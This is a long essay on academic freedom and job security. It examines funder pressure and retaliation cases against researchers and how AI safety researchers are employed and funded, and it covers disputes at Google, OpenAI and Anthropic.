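For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues asked researchers from 208 published trials about pressure from funders. The trials tested ways to improve people's diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. One researcher from each of 104 trials replied, and 98 of them answered the questions about funders. Eighteen of the 98, or 18 percent, reported at least one of seven kinds of pressure. The most common, which nine people reported, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavorable. Four reported that a funder had tried to discredit someone on the research team.

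None of this pressure came in trials that only companies or only philanthropic funders had paid for. It would be a mistake to conclude that these funders interfere less than governments do. Suppose that companies alone had paid for ten of the trials, and that each trial had the same 18 percent chance of pressure as the rest. The chance of finding no pressure in any of them would be

$$0.82^{10} \approx 0.14$$

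or about one in seven. Finding none in ten trials would even be compatible with a true rate of about one in four. The trials were also of a kind that gives companies little reason to interfere. A company that sells alcohol has more at stake in research on whether drinking causes cancer than in a trial of a school program.

The comparison between two kinds of government funder is almost as weak. About 28 percent of authors with money from government departments, local councils and similar bodies reported pressure (nine people), against 19 percent of those with money from agencies that exist only to fund research (five people). The difference would fit with officials being more likely to interfere when they have a policy to defend. After McCrabb and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the odds of pressure were 2.2 times as high with the first kind of funder, but the data were compatible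 with anything from 0.4 to 12 times.

Even the overall rate is uncertain. It could be as low as 9 percent if none of the authors who did not reply had experienced pressure, or as high as 59 percent if all of them had. Because the team began with published trials, it could not reach anyone whose funder had suppressed a trial completely. On the other hand, a report of "reluctance" might mean only that an official sounded disappointed on the telephone. The survey shows that funders sometimes put pressure on researchers doing ordinary public-health work, but not whether tenure helped them resist, because McCrabb and colleagues did not compare authors by type of job.

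#### A veto that a court removed

An employer can also require approval before publication, though a government employer has to respect the Constitution when it does. In February 2025 the US Military Academy at West Point ordered faculty to get permission before addressing any outside audience in their areas of expertise while on duty or using the academy's name. WAMC's *Judge rules in favor of West Point law professor suing academy* (2026) reports that the order covered journal publications, interviews and social media, and that faculty could lose their jobs for disobeying it. Tim Bakken, a civilian who had taught law there since 2000, sued the academy.

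Higher Ed Dive's *West Point civilian speech policies ruled unconstitutional* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked the order for civilian professors. She relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech only from the government, so it would not have helped Dong against Boots. Bakken told WAMC that colleagues had ostracized him and that many were still afraid to talk to him. They know that an employer can informally make life unpleasant even for someone with a legal right to speak.

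### Attacks on reputation

If a company can't stop professors from publishing, it can try to persuade people not to believe them. In 1997, Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began testing the weedkiller atrazine on frogs for a panel of scientists funded by its manufacturer. He left the panel in 2000 after disagreements about his results and who controlled their publication. He then repeated the research with other funding. In 2002, by which time he had tenure, he reported that some male frogs developed ovaries after exposure to atrazine at a thirtieth of the legal limit for drinking water.

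Water suppliers later sued the manufacturer, by then called Syngenta, over atrazine in their water, and the case made many of the company's internal documents public. In one set of notes, a communications manager listed discrediting Hayes as a goal and included ideas such as investigating his funding and asking journals to retract his papers. Syngenta settled the lawsuit in 2012 for $105 million without admitting fault.

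Syngenta maintains that atrazine is safe at the levels found in the environment, and that larger studies, which it funded, failed to reproduce Hayes's results. Scientists still disagree about what atrazine does to frogs. Syngenta also accuses Hayes of harassing its employees with obscene and aggressive emails, and in 2010 it published a collection of them and complained to Berkeley. Hayes did write crude and taunting messages to the company. The notes are good evidence that people at Syngenta wanted to damage his reputation, but they don't show whether his results were right.

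Hayes kept his professorship, and tenure probably helped. Without it, Berkeley could have cited the emails as a respectable reason to let him go, whatever it thought of his science. But tenure could not protect him from the company's campaign to discredit him among journalists, regulators and other scientists. A reviewer who has heard that a researcher is unreliable may give her next grant application a lower score, even if the reviewer has never spoken to the company.

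### Pressure through the institution

Jane Stanford had to go through the university's president to get rid of Edward Ross. Companies can also go through the leaders of a university or hospital that wants their money, and those leaders may act against a researcher without being asked.

Nancy Olivieri was a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and a professor at the University of Toronto. In the 1990s she ran trials of deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from people who need frequent blood transfusions. Apotex, a Canadian drug company, paid for part of the research and supplied the drug. By early 1996 Olivieri was worried that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients. The hospital's research ethics committee told her to inform the patients. In May Apotex ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she disclosed her concerns. One of her contracts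 had a confidentiality clause, as Dong's did. She told her patients anyway, later identified a possible risk to the liver, and published her findings in 1998.

During the dispute, the University of Toronto was discussing a gift from Apotex of about C$20 million for a new research building. The university's president also lobbied the Canadian government over drug regulations on the company's behalf, and later apologized for doing so. In January 1999 the hospital removed Olivieri as head of its program for inherited blood disorders. It restored much of her position within weeks, after prominent scientists from abroad intervened.

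Three professors commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded in 2001 that Apotex had violated Olivieri's academic freedom and that neither the hospital nor the university had supported her effectively. Apotex has always denied that she had found a serious danger. It maintained that deferiprone worked, that she had misread the data and that it had ended the trials for legitimate reasons. European regulators approved the drug in 1999, and American regulators did so in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. Their approval supports the view that deferiprone is useful, but Olivieri still had a duty to warn patients about a risk she believed was real.

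Olivieri was a professor, but Toronto's clinical professors worked mainly for hospitals and generally didn't have tenure. Tenure would have made it harder to end her professorship. It might not have saved her position as head of the program, because tenure usually protects a professor's academic post but not a management job. It also would not have stopped Apotex from ending the trials or obliged the university to pay her legal costs. She kept working partly because scientists with no connection to the hospital took up her case.

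Ignacio Chapela had more to lose because he was still on the tenure track. In 1998 a department at Berkeley signed a five-year, $25 million research agreement with Novartis, a Swiss drug and agriculture company. The company received two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the research money, as well as first rights to negotiate for a share of the department's discoveries. Chapela, a microbial ecologist in another department of the same college, was one of the agreement's most prominent critics. In 2001 he and a student, David Quist, reported in *Nature* that genes from engineered corn had spread to native corn in Mexico. Other scientists criticized their methods, and in 2002 the journal announced that the evidence had not justified publication.

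Chapela's department voted 32 to 1 to give him tenure, but a campus-wide committee opposed it, and Berkeley turned him down in 2003. Chapela blamed his criticism of the Novartis agreement and pointed out that a member of the committee had ties to it. The university denied any connection. The dispute over the *Nature* paper gave the university an academic reason to hesitate, and nobody has shown that Novartis asked for anything. But Berkeley's faculty senate had commissioned reviewers from Michigan State University to study the agreement, and in 2004 they concluded that it had played a role in the tenure decision. After protests, a lawsuit and a new review, Berkeley granted him tenure in 2005.

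Hayes and Chapela worked at Berkeley at the same time, and both had offended makers of agricultural products. Hayes had tenure, so the university would have needed cause to dismiss him, and his opponents had to persuade other people to distrust him instead. Chapela did not yet have tenure, and the university could end his employment by denying it. Two people are too few to prove much, and the evidence against them differed, but this is the difference that tenure would be expected to make.

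### When the state changes the rules

A donor who wants a tenured professor dismissed has to persuade the university to break its rules, but a state legislature can rewrite those rules and also provides much of a public university's budget. Texas combined these powers in a law that took effect in September 2025, which created an ombudsman who can investigate universities, including over the state's ban on diversity programs. According to KSAT's *Universities to detail progress on new Texas law* (2026), he can recommend that lawmakers stop a university from spending state money until it corrects a violation. A university that could lose access to all its state money has a strong reason to restrain its professors before anyone complains.

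Other changes affect tenure more directly. The mildest is post-tenure review, a regular evaluation of researchers who already have tenure. In August 2026, the trustees of the University of Alabama System adopted a policy of review every five years (Everett, 2026, *UA System trustees put tenured professors under five-year review*). Auburn, the state's other main public university, followed in November with review every six years (Greenberg, 2026, *Tenured Auburn Faculty Must Undergo Review Every 6 Years*). Such a review doesn't threaten critics if other scholars carry it out and the worst result is a plan for improvement. Otherwise, it can become a pretext for dismissal.

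Utah may reduce tenure protections further. *Utah Legislative Audit Suggests Reducing Tenure Protections* (Quinn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state's legislative auditor recommended that lawmakers consider "streamlining" the dismissal of tenured professors and forbidding public universities to offer more protection than state law does. The second proposal is more serious because it would stop a university from promising its researchers anything better. A Texas law has already given administrators more authority to fire tenured professors, according to *A conservative senator reshaped Texas colleges* (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

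In February 2026, Oklahoma's governor barred regional public universities and community colleges from granting tenure to new hires. Oklahoma Watch's *Stitt's tenure ban is costing Oklahoma's rural universities their top candidates* (2026) reports that East Central University had failed to fill two of four vacancies after several candidates withdrew. This supports the old argument that tenure helps universities recruit. The order probably has little effect on criticism of research funders, since it exempts the state's two main research universities.

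#### Closing the program

A university can also get rid of tenured professors by closing the programs they work in. Kentucky now lets its public universities dismiss faculty for reasons short of financial exigency, including a budget shortfall or low enrollment in one program. Truthout's *State Lawmakers Are Increasingly Meddling in the Affairs of Public Universities* reports that the legislature overrode the governor's veto of the measure. In September 2026 Frank Fernandez, who studies higher education at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told The EDU Ledger that some states were replacing the exigency standard with softer language, such as a department's failure to fit the university's "strategic priorities".

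When a university closes a program, it is very hard to tell whether anyone meant to remove a particular professor. The University of North Texas, for example, gave budgetary reasons for its decision to eliminate more than 70 programs. The programs included women's and gender studies and Mexican American studies, which conservative politicians dislike, but also geology, dance and linguistics. Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University said he knew of no conclusive evidence that politically unpopular departments were closing at higher rates than others with similar enrollments and finances.

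#### Dismissals and the courts

Some universities have fired tenured professors. In September 2025 Tom Alter, a historian at Texas State University, spoke at an online socialist conference about organizing to overthrow the US government. A video of his remarks spread on social media, and the university fired him for inciting political violence. Alter says his words were taken out of context and that Governor Greg Abbott ordered the dismissal by telephone. Whitford (2026), in *Texas's Blue Wave Could Help Ousted Professors Win Cases*, also describes pressure on the university's president from Abbott and other state Republicans.

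A court order briefly returned Alter to his job before the university fired him again. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Former Texas State professor fired over socialism conference speech shares renewed hope*, the state appealed a ruling that allowed him to sue for reinstatement, and he was still waiting 14 months after his dismissal. His best hope may be the new Democratic governor, elected in November 2026, who will be able to appoint members of the board that oversees the university.

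San José State University in California accused Sang Hea Kil, a tenured professor, of misconduct during pro-Palestinian protests in 2024. A faculty committee found that she had broken protest rules in two of three incidents, but called the case for dismissal "meager" and recommended no punishment. The university's president dismissed her anyway in November 2025. Reichman (2026), in *A Big Win for Academic Freedom*, reports that an arbitrator ordered her reinstatement the following June. The president's decision was not final because her union's contract gave her a right to binding arbitration. Professors whose final appeal is to the university's own board lack that protection.

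Universities can also punish tenured researchers without dismissing them. The University of Pittsburgh suspended a tenured professor for a year without pay and removed him from an endowed chair, which is a donor-funded post. Morse (2026) reports in *Pitt Can't Appeal Due Process Loss In Professor's Suit* that a federal judge found that this violated his right to due process. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a group that defends free speech, describes a similar case in *Texas university keeps professor on suspension for over a year*. A tenured professor at a public university in Texas had been barred from campus for 16 months without a hearing. A researcher barred from campus still has tenure but may be unable to reach her laboratory.

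Political pressure on professors increased sharply in 2025. FIRE's *Professors are being squeezed on all sides* counts 114 cases of politicians trying to silence faculty that year, against 102 in the previous 25 years combined. FIRE has campaigned on the issue, and its count depends partly on which cases it hears about, but a jump from about four a year to 114 is too big to come mainly from changes in record-keeping. When tenure fails, professors at public universities can sometimes rely on the First Amendment, which does not bind private universities. The Supreme Court has not decided how far it covers professors' research and teaching, but FIRE reports that every federal appeals court to directly consider whether it covers them has ruled that it does.

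Alter and Kil got into trouble for political speech and protest, much as the AAUP's founders would have expected. Their cases show that a public university may dismiss a tenured professor under pressure, and that she may need a year or more to get her job back. The cases are weaker evidence of what would happen to a researcher who published a finding that embarrassed the state, because politicians react quickly to a short video of a professor calling for revolution but few of them read toxicology journals.

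In an older case that did involve research, the University of California, Los Angeles, refused to reappoint James Enstrom after his research had questioned the environmental standards of the state, which ran the university. He sued, and the university settled for $140,000. Like Ross, Enstrom needed the university to keep renewing his post.

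## How AI safety researchers are employed

Enstrom's job depended on his university renewing his post. Many researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, are in a similar position. Most are commonly said to live on short grants or work for the AI companies whose products they study. The available counts roughly support this, though the largest group may be people with ordinary jobs at non-profits, which themselves depend on grants.

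### How many there are and who employs them

The most detailed public tally of the field dates from September 2025. Its compiler found AI safety organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The result was about 620 people in technical research, such as testing AI models or working out how they function internally, and about 490 in policy, governance and advocacy. Grouping the technical organizations by employer gives this approximate split:

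| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits and independent researchers | 280 | 45% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 14% |
| Smaller companies | 70 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |

The tally's figure of 85 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined is probably far too low. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, found 373 at those three companies and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and it defined safety work broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts and people who protect users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic replied that even these numbers were too low, but they declined to provide their own.

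Replacing the tally's numbers with Glass.ai's raises companies' share of technical safety researchers from about a quarter to about half. The share therefore depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. An engineer who stops a chatbot from encouraging delusions does useful safety work, but she may have little in common with someone studying whether future systems will deceive their makers.

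The tally has other errors, in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, estimated that the center had 18 technical staff, while the tally listed 10. The tally counts one non-profit twice and omits many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a 2026 post, describes a newer attempt to count the field, made that spring for MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. It explains that some people appeared at several organizations and were easy to count twice, while contractors, including the person doing the counting, were easy to miss.

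People who live on personal grants are the hardest to find because they don't appear on any organization's staff page. The tally includes only a few researchers who work alone, so it cannot show how many people depend on short personal grants.

Nobody appears to have published a count of tenured AI safety researchers. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities, and about half of the respondents held academic positions, but an academic position can be anything from a permanent chair to a short postdoctoral contract. The tally lists 16 university groups with an average of about eight members, but most members of a typical research group are students and postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term posts.

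Company and non-profit staff together make up about 70 percent of technical researchers in the tally, or about 80 percent with Glass.ai's numbers. The common claim is therefore fairly accurate if it includes people whose employers depend on grants, but less so if it means that most researchers personally hold a short grant or work at a leading AI company.

### What the contracts allow

The usual terms of these posts vary a great deal, and some jobs with no end date are less secure than they look.

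| Post | Usual length | Who can end it, and how | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor | No end date | University, for stated causes after a hearing, or in a financial emergency | University, with grants for research costs |
| Tenure-track professor | Five to seven years | University, by denying tenure | University, with grants for research costs |
| Postdoctoral researcher | One to three years | University, by letting the contract lapse | Usually the principal investigator's grants |
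| Company researcher in the US | No end date | Company, at any time for any lawful reason | Company, partly in shares |
| Non-profit researcher in the US | Usually no end date | Non-profit, at any time for any lawful reason, or when its grants run out | Mostly grantmakers |
| Research fellow in a training program | A few months to a year | Program, by letting the fellowship end | Grantmakers or a company |
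| Independent grantee | A few months to a year | Grantmaker, by declining to renew | Grantmaker |
| Government researcher | Often a fixed term | Government, by letting the term end or under civil service rules | Taxpayers |

A non-profit can't promise its staff more years of work than it can pay for. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's donors, Redwood Research recently received more than $70 million over two years. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, and its grant came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Few non-profits get so much money at once, but the grant covers less than half the length of a tenure track.

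Individual grantees have shorter terms and fewer protections. For years the Long-Term Future Fund was a leading funder of people working alone, often through stipends for six months or a year. In August 2026 it announced that it was closing. From September 4, people seeking Coefficient's help to move into the field also had to apply elsewhere, because BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, had taken over Coefficient's career-transition program. A grantee who had planned on a renewal would have had to win over new people, though neither change was a reprisal.

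A funder can also back out before a grant begins. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large AI safety funder, withdrew one researcher's recommended grant three days after announcing it, citing public statements it found objectionable. A university would have to hold a hearing before dismissing a tenured professor for the same reason.

Researchers at AI companies have little job security but often have good alternatives. Fortune (2025) reports that demand for leading AI researchers far exceeds supply, so someone who loses a job at one company may soon find another. In the earlier formula, this reduces the loss from dismissal, though the probability of dismissal may still be high. That helps a researcher who wants to criticize one company's product, but it helps less if her finding embarrasses the whole industry, because her most likely new employers are the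 other companies in it. She may also lose valuable shares when she leaves.

Some Google DeepMind contracts reportedly bar researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they leave. California law makes most such clauses unenforceable, so they are less of a problem for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there.

### Why long posts are scarce

One reason is that the field is young. The compiler of the 2025 tally estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 21 percent a year. If so, the share who were already in the field seven years earlier can be no more than

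$$\frac{1}{1.21^7} \approx 0.26$$

Roughly three-quarters of AI safety researchers have been in the field for less time than the longest standard tenure track. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Universities looking for a tenured professor of AI safety would have had few experienced candidates.

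Temporary posts have become the normal way into the field. One estimate from April 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, more than three times the total number of technical researchers in the tally. Some people complete more than one fellowship, but there are still far more short posts than permanent jobs for people to move into.

Funders' desire to move quickly may also keep posts short, though speed alone doesn't explain short grants, since a funder could make a ten-year grant after a two-week review. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to fill "time-sensitive gaps", according to Manifund, and Lightcone Commons, a new platform that distributes money from several donors, aims to hold a funding round every month. If the most useful research changes from year to year, a funder that pays for ten years of one person's work gives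 up the chance to spend the money on something better. There is little public evidence on how often AI safety funders have considered and rejected longer commitments.

KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. Stern's study of biologists suggested that scientists will give up 20 to 30 percent of their salary for freedom. If so, a university can compete with a company when the pay gap is about that size, but not when the company pays several times as much. New York University's alignment research group closed in 2024, after its leader, Sam Bowman, went to work at Anthropic.

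Companies also have the computers and the models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. At a company of that size, even this small share is probably far more than a university group could afford. One recommendation from the MATS Research interviews was to give researchers access to production codebases, the software behind companies' products. A tenured professor may still need a company's permission to do research that depends on such access.

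Research from companies is also cited more. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared company and university papers on generative AI. After adjusting for topic, company papers had up to about a 9 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, against less than 2 percent for university papers. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the leading universities. The companies' fame probably accounts for some of this, but the prospect of more citations may still attract ambitious young researchers.

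University departments' views on AI safety are harder to establish, since nobody seems to have surveyed their hiring committees. The best available clue is the papers published at the three leading machine learning conferences, which computer science departments weigh heavily. By one count, 657 of these papers were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but only 34 were on scheming and deception and 27 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Someone who works on interpretability can therefore build a conventional academic record more easily. But the gap might only mean that more people work on interpretability, so it isn't good evidence that departments dislike the other subjects.

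### How few funders there are

Most AI safety researchers outside companies and governments depend on a few donors. Manifund lists about $570 million in AI safety donations for 2025, and $409 million of that, or 72 percent, came from Coefficient Giving. The total counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and it leaves out grants that Coefficient did not publish. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

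The average Coefficient grant in these figures was about $1.8 million, and the average SFF grant was about $390,000. A non-profit that lost an average Coefficient grant would need four or five average SFF grants to replace it. A few very large grants pull Coefficient's average up, so the gap would be smaller for many organizations. Many non-profits would also struggle to pay their staff while they waited for a new grant. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on April 22 and published its recommendations more than five months later, on September 30.

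Separate funders may depend on the same donors. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in 2026, and he is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz and Tuna's money also supports some of the journalism about the field. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's primary funder. A researcher who worried that Moskovitz or Tuna might punish a critic would have trouble finding enough money elsewhere. The worry alone could make her cautious, although none of this means that they would punish anyone.

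The number of people who make the decisions matters as well as the number of donors. SFF gives about 40 people their own budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. Suppose that each of them had an independent 5 percent chance of supporting an unpopular project. The chance that at least one would support it is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

With a single decision-maker, it would be 5 percent. The real advantage is smaller because SFF's decision-makers know many of the same people and are likely to share some opinions about who is worth funding. SFF also asks a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding advice on contested grants, and at least three of them do AI safety research. An applicant who has criticized one of those organizations might reasonably wonder what it will tell SFF.

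Funding has become less concentrated. Coefficient planned to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026, including some unrelated to AI. That is a little over half of the roughly $1.85 billion the listed funders expected to give. The number of wealthy donors may soon grow much more. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut, according to KSL. Many employees could not sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much they will give to AI safety.

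More donors would make it easier for a researcher to keep working after losing one, but many of the new donors would owe their fortunes to an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expected to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A researcher whose findings hurt an AI company's share price could reduce her own funder's wealth.

Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and Tuna moved the stake, by then worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit in 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Astralis, a European foundation, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Its grantees can criticize those companies without offending its donors, but they still need Astralis to renew their grants.

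### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Researchers who work at a university can still lose their jobs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centers to study the dangers of advanced AI. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

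Outside donors still supported the institute. Open Philanthropy had given it millions of pounds, and the freeze on fundraising suggests that donors were willing to give more. The money couldn't save the researchers' jobs because the faculty controlled their contracts. Bostrom blamed the closure on bureaucracy, while Oxford said that it made the decision after considering how best to organize its research.

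There is no good evidence that Oxford was punishing the institute for a finding. Bostrom drew widespread criticism in January 2023 for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. This may have made the university less willing to help, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier. Oxford, like Stanford in the case of Edward Ross, only had to let the contracts run out.

Permanent contracts would have protected the staff better, but still less than American tenure, because British universities have been able to make newly appointed academics redundant since Parliament changed the law in 1988. Oxford would have had to follow a redundancy procedure, which would have required it to explain its decision and perhaps look for other posts for the staff.

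### Company money in secure university posts

Even professors with tenure may depend on AI companies for research money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked for the funding sources of tenured and tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla compared this funding with the tobacco industry's earlier support for academics, which helped the industry influence research and improve its public image.

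Many of the professors did not disclose their funding, so the share among all of them could have been quite different. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether the money changed anyone's findings. Their figures do show that computer scientists with tenure, or the prospect of it, still sought money from the industry. Some may have needed it to pay students, though others could have done without it.

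The study is old, and no newer survey seems to have repeated it for AI safety. But companies still pay for university research. According to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* (2025), a Bulgarian news report, OpenAI's non-profit gave grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to more than ten universities in 2024. Its largest grant, of $1 million, went to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which announced in May 2025 that it was dissolving and laying off staff.

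Professors may also want to work for these companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes academics as constantly moving to company laboratories and back. A tenured professor who hopes to spend a few years at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it has never funded her.

Some company money now reaches researchers through a government. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund of more than £27 million called the Alignment Project. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business among the project's backers, along with several philanthropic funders. Pooling the money could make it harder for one company to cut off a particular critic, as long as the institute makes the final funding decisions and the companies keep contributing when they dislike the results.

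## What happened to researchers who criticized AI companies and AI safety funders

AI companies pay many of the researchers who look for faults in their products, and some of these researchers have had public disputes with their employers. Others have clashed with a university that takes money from technology companies, or have worried about offending the foundations that fund AI safety work. In the disputes, the two sides usually disagree about whether the criticism was the cause.

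### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI. Neither had tenure. In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a tenured linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. With their coauthors, they surveyed earlier research on how much energy the models use, the prejudice in their training text, and how easily their fluent writing misleads people. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, quotes an academic who found the paper "middle of the road," but it covered the risks of a technology that Google's search engine already relied on.

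That November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of everyone who worked at Google. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more open. She wrote that she would otherwise leave once her team was ready. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email. Google maintains that Gebru resigned.

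Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the explanation that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, sent to staff. He wrote that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had received it one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, says the paper had cleared Google's approval process before submission. Both accounts could be true, because Dean acknowledged that someone had approved the paper but objected that nobody had waited for the reviewers. The missing research is a less convincing reason for retraction, because authors routinely fix such gaps and the conference accepted the paper.

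Simonite could not find out who decided to block the paper, or why. Gebru had also criticized Google's treatment of women and Black employees for years, and one colleague described her behavior as "very far outside the norm." Other Google researchers said they could usually talk managers out of their objections to a paper. Google may therefore have been reacting to several years of criticism, most of it unrelated to language models.

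Mitchell publicly defended Gebru and began collecting evidence of discrimination. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her five weeks later. The company accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, while Simonite's sources said she had used a script to retrieve her own notes from her work email. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that her union was concerned the suspension was retaliation.

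Tenure would probably have helped Gebru more than Mitchell. Google would have had to put its charges against Gebru in writing and defend them at a hearing, and an angry email to colleagues is a weak reason to dismiss a researcher. She might still have lost her management position. Google's accusation against Mitchell, if true, could justify dismissal even under tenure, though a hearing would have tested it. Job security alone would not have let either woman publish freely, because Google also claimed the right to approve its researchers' papers.

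The paper's seven authors took the same scientific position but had different employers. Bender gave a draft to a reporter and spoke under her own name, which she considered proof of the value of academic freedom. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), she asked the magazine not to name her Google coauthors, for fear of repercussions. Google didn't let its remaining staff sign the final version, so it was published without three of the names. The published author list, given in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, includes the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell."

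Bender's tenure doesn't fully explain the difference. Her graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major also signed the paper, despite having much less job security than a professor. She could do so because she didn't work for Google. Not working for the company they criticized protected both of them, and may have mattered more than tenure.

The dispute also affected people who had not written the paper. Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained internally that company lawyers had changed his own paper on language models to play down the problems it reported. Google later told its researchers that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 Google grant in protest.

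### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can also lose money for criticizing a company after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned by working there. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed.

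Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company, although refusing put his vested equity at risk. He said the equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it.

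Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the threat and released most former employees from their promises, so Kokotajlo did not have to give up his stake.

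The clause could have kept people quiet even if Altman was right that OpenAI had never used it. An employee with $1.7 million at stake who saw only a one in ten chance of losing it would have faced an expected loss of $170,000 if she spoke out. She couldn't have found out the real risk, because others who had signed couldn't discuss their agreements.

Tenure would not have helped these departing employees, since it protects a job and they were giving theirs up. They needed a contract that let them keep their earnings whatever they said after leaving. If current employees knew about the agreement, it could also discourage them from criticizing the company, even if they didn't expect to be fired, because a researcher who plans to leave in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever will handle her departure.

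### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic employees' shares begin to vest after six months, so he left without any. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts on X, he accused both of racing toward AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". The headline of his interview called him a whistleblower, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried that it would do so under pressure.

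Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, partly agreed with Coxon. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger wrote this publicly while Anthropic still employed him at will.

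Tenure would have done little for Coxon, because nobody dismissed him. It would have let him stay and object, but he objected to the work itself. Leaving early made his warning easier to believe because, as he pointed out, he no longer had any reason to raise Anthropic's valuation. The AAUP's 1915 argument about appearing independent applies here. His OpenAI equity complicates this a little, since bad publicity for Anthropic could help OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI just as harshly.

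### Joan Donovan at Harvard

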